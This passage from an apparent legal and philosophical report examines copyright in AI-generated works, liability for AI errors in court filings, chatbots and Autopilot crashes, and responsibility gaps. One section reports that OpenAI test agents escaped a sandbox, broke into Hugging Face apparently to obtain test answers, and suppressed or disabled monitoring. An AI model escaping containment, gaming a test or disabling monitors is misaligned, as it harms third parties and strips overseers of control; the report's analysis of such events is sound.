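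Lee has a point, because the user who replaces the trail with a stream also types a prompt and picks from the results, just for a smaller area. The Office can reply that the user decided where the stream would go. But the system determined what the stream looks like, so by the Office's reasoning the user would own the placement and little else.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to the U.S. Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* recounts that the application named Thaler's AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and Thaler as the owner. The Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2025. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author because many of its provisions make no sense otherwise. For example, copyright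 generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or widower.

On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case without giving reasons, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). This left the D.C. Circuit's decision in place. But the courts did not have to decide how much a human must contribute, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture on its own.

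### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's case raises that question. He used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place at the Colorado State Fair. His September 2022 copyright application named him as the author and did not mention AI, but the Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Allen worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney returned four images. He chose one image, had Midjourney produce variations on it, and accepted one of those. He then retouched the picture in Photoshop and increased its resolution. Allen refused to disclose the prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick.

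The Office's examiner accepted that Allen had added creative work of his own after Midjourney generated the image. The Office was willing to consider registering that work if Allen disclaimed the generated image. He declined and sued in September 2024. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports his arguments that more than 600 prompts easily meet copyright's low standard of originality and that using AI is no different from using a camera.

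In its January 2026 brief, the Office replied that Allen could only accept each image whole or reject it and try again. Nothing in the record indicated that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. The brief also quotes a warning in Midjourney's instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

The Office's account slightly understates Allen's influence. The Office itself described Midjourney's variations as resembling the chosen image in style and composition, so his choice shaped the next images, though he couldn't determine what would change. In a footnote, the Office set aside newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. A user who can change only the colour of a dress with such a model would have a stronger claim than Allen, because the dice comparison fits less well.

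The case was still pending in federal court in Colorado on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Another law firm, McBrayer, had expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. A ruling may not settle how much prompting is enough. Judges interpret the statute for themselves but defer to an agency's findings of fact, and the record does not contain Allen's prompts. The Office also argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for reconsideration.

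### Decisions abroad that credit the user

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that Chinese law protected a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that the user, a man surnamed Li, was its author. Li had sued someone surnamed Liu for infringing his rights in the picture. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court ruled this way mainly because Li had selected over 150 prompts and then made further adjustments, which showed that the picture resulted from his "intellectual achievements" and reflected his personalised expression.

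Both the Beijing court and the US Copyright Office require a human author, but they look for different evidence. The Office asks whether the user controlled how the system turned the prompts into a picture, while the court asked whether the picture reflected the user's own choices, including the choice of prompts. Repeated prompting, which the Office dismisses as rolling the dice again, can therefore be evidence of authorship in Beijing. The Beijing ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

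Other governments have taken positions in between. Under Japan's 2024 guidelines, the relevant factors are the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among the results, and any later human changes. Korean guidance is closer to the American approach, with copyright covering only the parts a human has changed or a creative arrangement of the outputs.

The United Kingdom has a much older rule for works that a computer generates without a human author. The person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" counts as its author, and the work is protected for fifty years. Someone in Britain could therefore own the copyright in a picture without having determined any of its expression. But the British government found in 2022 that no court had applied the rule to AI, and it is unclear whether the user or the company that built the system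 makes the necessary arrangements.

### Six hundred images and a repainted sky

Suppose a designer revises a prompt 600 times to get a picture of a harbour, picks one of the images, and repaints the sky by hand. The results below are inferences from each approach.

| Approach | The harbour | The repainted sky |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Copyright Office | Nobody owns it | The designer owns it if the repainting is creative |
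| Allen's argument | The designer owns it | The designer owns it |
| Beijing Internet Court | The designer probably owns it, if the prompts show personal choices | The designer owns it |
| Japanese guidelines | Depends on the prompts, attempts and selection | The designer probably owns it |
| Korean guidance | Nobody owns it | The designer owns it if the repainting is creative |
| British rule on computer-generated works | Protected, but the owner could be the designer or the AI company | The designer owns it if the repainting is creative |

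Under the American approach, a rival could copy the harbour and paint a different sky above it. If the designer had only removed a few specks, the rival could probably copy the whole picture. To register the picture, the designer would have to disclaim the AI-generated part.

If the designer had instead clicked "generate" 600 times on the same three-word prompt, the case in Beijing would be weaker, because the court would have few choices to credit. If the designer had arranged thirty of the images in a book, the Copyright Office would probably recognise copyright in the arrangement. If the harbour had started as the designer's own drawing, the designer would own the copyright in whatever parts of the drawing were still visible.

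### Owning a text and answering for it

If someone asks an AI system for an article about a local builder and publishes it unedited, nobody owns the copyright in the article, in the Copyright Office's view. But if the article falsely accuses the builder of fraud, the builder may still be able to sue the person who published it, because libel law covers publishing a false statement as well as writing one. This mismatch between ownership and liability predates AI, since a newspaper can be liable for printing a reader's letter whose copyright it doesn't own.

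This is arguably unfair. The publisher doesn't own the article, and competitors may copy it freely, because the law treats the machine as having determined the words. Yet when the builder sues, the law holds the publisher answerable for those same words. It can also seem odd that clicking "publish" once gives enough control for liability when writing 600 prompts doesn't give enough for ownership.

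Copyright and liability serve different purposes. Copyright stops others from copying a work, often for more than a century, and the usual justification is that this encourages people to create. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, said that protecting expression determined by a machine "would undermine rather than further the constitutional goals of copyright", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). Liability protects people whom a publication harms, and the builder loses the same customers whoever wrote the accusation. The control that matters for liability is control over whether to publish, which the publisher had.

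The reply seems right, because making the two rules match would have worse results. If only authors could be liable, a publisher could avoid responsibility by having a machine write everything. If everyone who accepted responsibility for an output owned it, a company could generate millions of pictures, accept responsibility for them all, and stop others from using them.

The complaint is stronger when the person had no real chance to check the output, like the sales operator who had 1.25 seconds for each sentence. But the lack of time to check would make it unfair to hold that operator liable, even if the operator owned the copyright in the sentences.

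## Court cases on who answers for supervised and unsupervised AI

A customer who relied on the wrong price in the sales office would probably sue the company, and would not need to prove that the operator had time to block the price. Courts can hold people liable for a machine's output on several grounds, most of which do not require anyone to have supervised it well. A person can be liable for signing the output, repeating it, or offering the public the system that produced it. Someone whose job is to watch a machine can be liable for looking away. A California statute in force since January 2026 also bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

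### Lawyers who sign invented citations

A lawyer must sign every paper filed for a client in an American federal court. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, by signing, the lawyer certifies that the paper's legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer knows after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who made no such inquiry cannot use a sincere belief in a false citation as an excuse. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the signer is personally responsible and cannot delegate this responsibility.

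*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made AI-invented citations notorious. Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which supplied six court decisions that did not exist. When Schwartz asked whether one was real, ChatGPT answered that it was. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited.

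Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, careless checking was not enough and he had to find bad faith. He found it largely because the lawyers stood by their cited cases for weeks after Avianca reported that it could not locate them.

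Judges have since fined lawyers whose only part in an AI-assisted filing was signing it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming case about a hoverboard that allegedly caught fire, eight of the nine decisions cited in a motion did not exist. The lawyer who had used his firm's AI tool paid $3,000 and lost permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues whose signatures were on the motion but who had not read it paid $1,000 each. The judge in *Lexos Media v. Overstock* (2026), a patent case in Kansas, also fined the lawyers different amounts. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT paid $5,000, two who had signed without checking the citations paid $3,000 each, and the local counsel paid $1,000.

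The lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court case, was more sympathetic. He had written the brief himself, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without rereading it. Of its 23 quotations from court decisions, 21 were invented. The court fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. Having written the first draft did not help him, because he had vouched for the final version. The European Commission's labelling guidelines treat late AI edits similarly.

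Under Rule 11, good supervision can protect a lawyer. One who looks up every case and misses a subtle error has made a reasonable inquiry and should not be fined. But a lawyer can't plead lack of time as the sales operator could, because no brief goes out until somebody signs it, and a lawyer who hasn't read it can refuse to sign. A judge can't see who did the research or how carefully, and so needs one person who has agreed to answer for it. That is the justification for fining someone like LoDuca for a colleague's research, though it may seem harsh. Of the six candidate criteria, acceptance of responsibility therefore matters most here.

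### Repeating a machine's words

Under the common-law republication rule in libel, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as if he had made it first, whether or not he signed it. Someone who just delivers the statement, such as a bookseller, is liable only if he knew or had reason to know that it was defamatory. An editor who pastes an AI system's accusation against a local builder into an article publishes that accusation, and attributing it to the AI is no more a defence than attributing it to a neighbour would be.

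The builder must usually also prove fault. In the United States, a private person has to show at least negligence, and printing a chatbot's accusation without checking it would often qualify. A senator would have to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. This gives editors an odd incentive not to read the article, because an editor who reads it and has doubts is in a worse position against the senator than one who never reads it. The incentive has limits, since the Supreme Court has said that a publisher may be reckless if there were obvious reasons to distrust the source. It is now so well known that chatbots invent facts that this could be such a reason.

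Online publishers in the United States may have another defence under Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects people who repeat information that somebody else provided. The law is unsettled on whether text that an AI system composed at the publisher's own request counts as somebody else's.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court considered whether OpenAI was liable for false output from ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors would not have taken the output as fact. If the journalist had printed the accusation, his own readers would not have seen those warnings, so this argument would have been much weaker for him.

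### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Nobody at the company had repeated or approved this answer. The chatbot linked to another page of the site, which said that the airline did not give this discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

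Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. To establish negligent misrepresentation, he had to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. According to the tribunal, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

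The decision does not bind other courts or make companies liable for every chatbot error. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that could document thorough testing might avoid liability. But Air Canada was liable even though no employee had approved or monitored the chatbot's answers, because the airline had deployed it to answer customers' questions.

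Under this reasoning, the sales office would find it even harder to defend itself, because its operator saw the wrong price before the customer heard it. The operator's mistake would not protect the company, which is ordinarily responsible for its employees' carelessness at work. The customer would still have to show that it was reasonable to believe the price, which would be easier with a ten per cent discount than with a car for one dollar.

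### A test driver and a Tesla owner

The harm in these cases came from words that somebody could have checked at leisure, whereas people who supervise vehicles have to react within seconds. Two crashes thirteen months apart led to the Tempe prosecution, which concerned only the supervisor, and the Florida trial, which concerned only the maker.

Rafaela Vasquez was originally charged in the Uber case with negligent homicide. In Arizona, this means causing a death by failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the failure is a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have noticed. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, which means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness means knowing of the risk and disregarding it, so endangerment requires a more culpable state of mind than negligent homicide.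 But it does not require proof that the driver caused the death, which the defence would naturally have contested, given what Uber's software had done. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much of the blame belonged to Vasquez.

The other crash happened on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

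Most of the details about McGee below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which lists what the two sides agreed on before the trial.

| | Vasquez, 2018 | McGee, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Uber employee, paid to monitor a test car | Owner of the car, driving home |
| Where the person was looking | Down, at a phone | Down, for a dropped phone |
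| What an attentive driver could have done | Stopped about 42 feet short of Herzberg, according to Tempe police | Seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph |
| What the car had detected | Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, though it misclassified her | The stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe |
| Last alert before impact | 0.2 seconds | 1.65 seconds, when Autopilot shut itself off |
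| Emergency braking | Uber had deactivated it | Did not engage; the parties disputed whether McGee's use of the accelerator had disabled it |
| Result for the person | Guilty plea, three years' probation | Settled with the victims |
| Result for the company | No charges; a settlement with relatives | $243 million verdict, under appeal |

In both cases, the last alert came too late to help much. McGee's car covered 150 feet in 1.65 seconds, and a car at that speed needs roughly that distance to stop even if the driver brakes at once. Both drivers could do almost nothing after the alert, but they would have had time to prevent the crash if they had been paying attention. The parties in the Florida case agreed that McGee could have avoided or at least mitigated his.

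The two drivers also had different legal relationships with the companies. Vasquez was an employee, so Uber could expect to pay for Vasquez's negligence whether or not the software was at fault, and it settled with the victim's relatives within two weeks of the crash. McGee was a customer, so Tesla was not liable simply because he drove negligently, and the plaintiffs had to prove that the car or its warnings were defective.

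### What Tesla did about an inattentive driver

The plaintiffs mainly claimed that Autopilot's design was defective and that the defect was a "substantial factor" in their injuries, the causal test reported by Stempel (2025). A substantial factor need not be the only cause or the largest one. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the jury to consider two defects. Drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and the system did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

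There was evidence for both. The owner's manual warned drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. Drivers who ignored repeated warnings to pay attention received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until they shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months. He had one on the drive that ended in the crash and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

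McGee and Tesla were both inconsistent about the driver's role. McGee testified that it was his job to watch for stop signs and to control the car at all times, but he also thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla asked for a fully attentive driver in its manual, but it had said in an earlier commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, so it can't explain his behaviour, but it shows that Tesla advertised the human supervisor as nominal.

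Tesla had a serious argument about causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit, and about a minute before the crash the car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. According to the District Court's order, the parties agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the collision.

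That last point helps Tesla less than it seems to, because a carmaker makes its decisions months or years before a crash and is never well placed to act in the last five seconds. Tesla could have locked McGee out of Autopilot for a day after his tenth strikeout, or blocked it on that road. One expert thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and Judge Bloom left the question to the jury. According to Stempel, she also held that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

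### One third of the blame

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). These sums imply that the jury put the total harm at about $129 million. Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share, because Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own percentage of fault.

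The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, meant to punish and deter. So although jurors thought McGee twice as responsible as Tesla for the crash, more than four fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay was based on their view of its own conduct.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against the company. The cap would reduce the total to about $170 million. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. The case is pending before the federal appeals court for the region, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business group, has urged that court to reject what it sees as a new duty for carmakers to adopt safety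 features that are not industry standard.

The verdict may be overturned, and one jury's percentages are weak evidence of how others would divide the blame. An earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash ended in Tesla's favour, according to Marquette University Law School. The driver in that case had been drinking and was among the people suing, whereas Benavides and Angulo had been standing by the road. Because bystanders were not supervising the car, jurors can blame the driver heavily and still find that the company owes the victims money.

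### California's bar on blaming the machine

Tesla blamed a human being, but a company whose AI agent had no human supervisor might try to blame the agent. Under Assembly Bill 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

The law creates no new ground for suing, and the plaintiff must still prove every part of an existing claim. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations. Tesla could have made its whole case against McGee under this law. It could have argued that the driver caused the crash, or that no defect in the car did, but not that Autopilot was an independent actor whose choices were nobody's responsibility.

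AB 316 may change little, because software can't be sued and a court would probably have rejected the autonomy defence anyway, as the Canadian tribunal did. A more plausible defence is that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. A defendant can often escape liability if something unforeseeable intervened between its conduct and the harm, and an agent devising a plan nobody had imagined might qualify. AB 316 stops the defendant from relying on the agent's autonomy as such, but the defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen what happened. In practice, the two arguments may be hard to separate.

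If the person who set up the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh were sued for libel in California, AB 316 would bar them from arguing in their defense that the agent wrote and posted the article by itself. Shambaugh would still have to prove that the article contained false statements of fact and that the defendant was at fault. If the defendant had left the agent running, the fault would have to lie in how they set it up or in their failure to watch it.

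### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets. Nobody has suggested that a person at OpenAI approved the individual intrusions.

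This would make it harder to treat the attack as a crime by OpenAI's staff, since the main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access computers without authorisation. California has instead brought a civil suit over the company's own decisions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, relies on two state laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows the state to seek an end to a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

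The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says the company deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

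According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, its staff were on the loop in name only, because they had the authority to stop the agents but did not know there was anything to stop. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, adds that evaluators have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. That arrangement is weak if agents can interfere with the monitoring, and in October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state cites this disclosure in its suit, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

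OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. If other laboratories had the same problem, OpenAI's precautions may have been normal for the industry, but it would also be harder to call the escape unforeseeable.

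No court has ruled on these allegations. A judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading, whether its testing interfered with a public right, and how precisely the company needed to foresee what happened. California argues that a company that knows its models can find new security flaws, and sometimes deceive and disobey, should expect some attack on somebody. It doesn't claim that OpenAI expected this attack on this platform. On this argument, OpenAI's position resembles that of the commander in the Geneva draft, who remains responsible for the decision to send the weapon even if the weapon selected the target.

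AB 316 seems to prevent OpenAI from simply blaming the agents. However, the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and it is unclear how that applies when the state sues over a nuisance.

The amount at stake is just as uncertain. Xinhua reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for such a company. The penalties could be enormous if a court instead counted every user who had been misled, as Californian courts have sometimes done in cases of deceptive selling. The state has also asked for restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would force OpenAI to change how it works.

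### How supervision changes the bill

In most of these cases, better supervision would have prevented the harm, and sometimes it would also have been a defence. A lawyer who had looked up the citations would have found they were false, and an airline that had tested its chatbot properly might have shown reasonable care. Once the harm had happened, the lack of a competent supervisor mostly affected which of several parties paid and how much, rather than freeing everyone else from liability.

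*Benavides* is the clearest example because the jury divided the fault by percentage. If McGee had been a first-time user who glanced away for two seconds, jurors might have moved some of his 67% to Tesla. If Tesla had locked him out after each strikeout and he had got around the lockout, they might have moved most of Tesla's 33% to him. The total harm would have been $129 million either way, but the division still matters to the victims because few drivers could pay even half of that.

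The lawyers' fines follow a similar pattern on a small scale. The person who used the AI tool paid the most, those who signed without looking paid less, and nobody avoided a fine by blaming a colleague. In *Moffatt*, there was one company and no supervisor to share liability, so the company paid everything.

Criminal law is the exception. Prosecutors have to prove a particular defendant's state of mind, which makes the person nearest the machine easier to prosecute than the organisation that designed the job. Vasquez was the only party convicted over Herzberg's death, although federal investigators also criticised Uber. Elish's account of the moral crumple zone fits that outcome better than it fits *Benavides*, in which the driver took most of the blame but the carmaker owed far more money.

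For the eight sales calls, the company would almost certainly owe the customer whatever the law allows for the wrong price, whether the operator was watching one call, all eight or none. The operator's attention would matter later if the company tried to discipline the operator or recover its loss from the AI system's supplier. The supplier would then blame the operator for letting the price through, and the operator could cite the 1.25 seconds as a defence.

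## Philosophical accounts of control and responsibility

A court can order the sales company to pay for a wrong price without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame. Philosophers have worried more about blame, and two papers from the 2000s argued that nobody may deserve blame for the harm some machines cause.

### How a responsibility gap arises

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. The operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user because it describes what the product will do. For a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual.

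Machines that learn during use upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting to the traffic, and one leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting and the company loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. It also could not have removed such errors in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

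Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the buyers about its limitations, and they can't foresee every choice of a machine that learns. A commander would normally answer for a stray artillery shell, but holding the commander responsible becomes less fair the more the weapon selects its own targets. Putting the machine on trial would be pointless, because only something that can suffer can be punished.

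Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and enough knowledge of the situation.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does in use.
3. The people who deploy and operate it can't either.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So a learning machine can cause harms for which nobody deserves blame.

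Sparrow adds that it is wrong for armies to use a weapon if, typically, nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and will have to adapt its laws and moral practices.

In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers whether a human supervisor could defeat the argument by restoring an operator's control. An expert would verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, which he calls "the trivial solution". He dismisses the idea because the software was meant for places without experts, and nobody would need it if an expert were available. That reply is weaker now that many organisations use AI to help the experts they already have. He also argues, more convincingly today, that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than its operator, or one that works too fast and handles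 too many variables.

Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to give it up, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its supervisor. He also doubts that final approval is enough to make a human responsible. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire based on icons that software has labelled friend or foe. If a label is wrong, the pilot has approved the attack without the knowledge that blame requires.

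### Is there really a gap?

The premise about operators is the easiest to attack. People who release a machine they know will sometimes go wrong control the release and know the risk. Matthias partly concedes this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats it as a separate matter. He is right that taking a risk differs from causing a particular harm. The objection also gives no grounds for blaming anyone if the risk was reasonable and everyone took proper care.

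Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders don't fully control them but are too young to deserve full blame. The comparison partly helps his opponents, because a commander who sends children into battle has done something terrible whatever any particular child does next, so someone is guilty even if that person did not choose the victims. But the comparison also answers one objection. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the journal that published Sparrow's paper, contends that his argument rests on the incoherent idea that a machine could really choose a target and yet not be responsible for the choice. The idea is odd, but child soldiers show that someone can make a choice without being fully responsible for it.

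Other critics deny any gap exists. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls it "a mirage", on the grounds that AI systems built to maximise a score cannot bear responsibility, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. But Matthias and Sparrow already agree that the machine deserves no blame, and it doesn't follow that some person does. When lightning kills a golfer, for example, the lightning isn't responsible, and perhaps no person is either.

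Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that a military chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility among many people. This reply is better because it doesn't require anyone to have controlled the whole outcome. An official who bought the weapon without testing it and a commander who ignored the weather can each answer for their own part. But if each person made only a small, excusable mistake, their combined responsibility may still be less than the harm seems to call for.

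People might also close the gap by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever a machine does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on a result they couldn't predict. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists a related proposal by the philosopher Goetze that people can be vicariously responsible for a machine. Similarly, a parent might apologise and pay for a window their child has broken.

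The effect of such an agreement depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four types of responsibility gap. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why the harm happened, and in an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent it. A volunteer can promise to investigate, explain and compensate, and has a reason to prevent harm. But people can't make themselves guilty by promising to be, just as the parent who answers for the broken window didn't break it. The agreement must also be voluntary. A clerk who has to sign or lose the job is in much the same position as Sparrow's commander, who takes the blame for things the commander couldn't control.

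*The Start Button Problem* (2025) observes that societies can often settle legal liability by convention, but that no proposed solution to the moral gap has won general acceptance.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent responsibility gaps by specifying what control over an autonomous system requires. They adapt a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia may recognise a good reason to go outside and still be unable to go, so the process doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the process and derive two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

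**Tracking** requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on them. For example, a weapon under human control would behave differently if children were at the target. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. One image classifier correctly labelled new photographs of wolves and huskies, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this part of their theory from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which holds that people know something only if they would not believe it if it were false.

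The reasons can belong to a designer, a commander or even a legislator, not only to the person nearest the machine. They can also be bad reasons. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't spare civilians, to gain an advantage from an unlawful attack, has control over it in this sense and is plainly guilty.

This flexibility makes it harder to tell whose control a system is under. The AI system in the sales office might respond well to the managers' wish for more sales and badly to the operator's wish to quote honest prices. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral question. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level. By this definition,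 the company can control its sales campaign while the operator controls very little of any call.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but the blame traces back to the decision to drink.

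One person must meet both parts of the condition. Suppose the engineers who built the sales system know it sometimes misquotes prices, but assume the operators will catch the errors. The operators know they will have to answer for wrong prices, but believe the system hardly ever makes mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and commanders, and conclude that there is a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm. Training the operators might close the gap, and so might persuading the engineers that the errors are also their problem, but writing a name on an organisational chart does not.

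Tracing can also lead back to a supervisor's earlier choices. On this view, users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. An operator who agrees to supervise eight calls, knowing that nobody could follow them all, may deserve some blame for a price that was quoted too quickly to stop. A manager who assigned the eight calls and gave the operator no say would deserve much more blame.

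### Routine approval and real oversight

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking bases control mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows human reasons, rather than on the causal link between person and machine. Baum and Laux instead focus on the causal link. They distinguish a person in the loop, who is part of the process, from a person on the loop, who corrects it from outside, by asking what would happen without that person.

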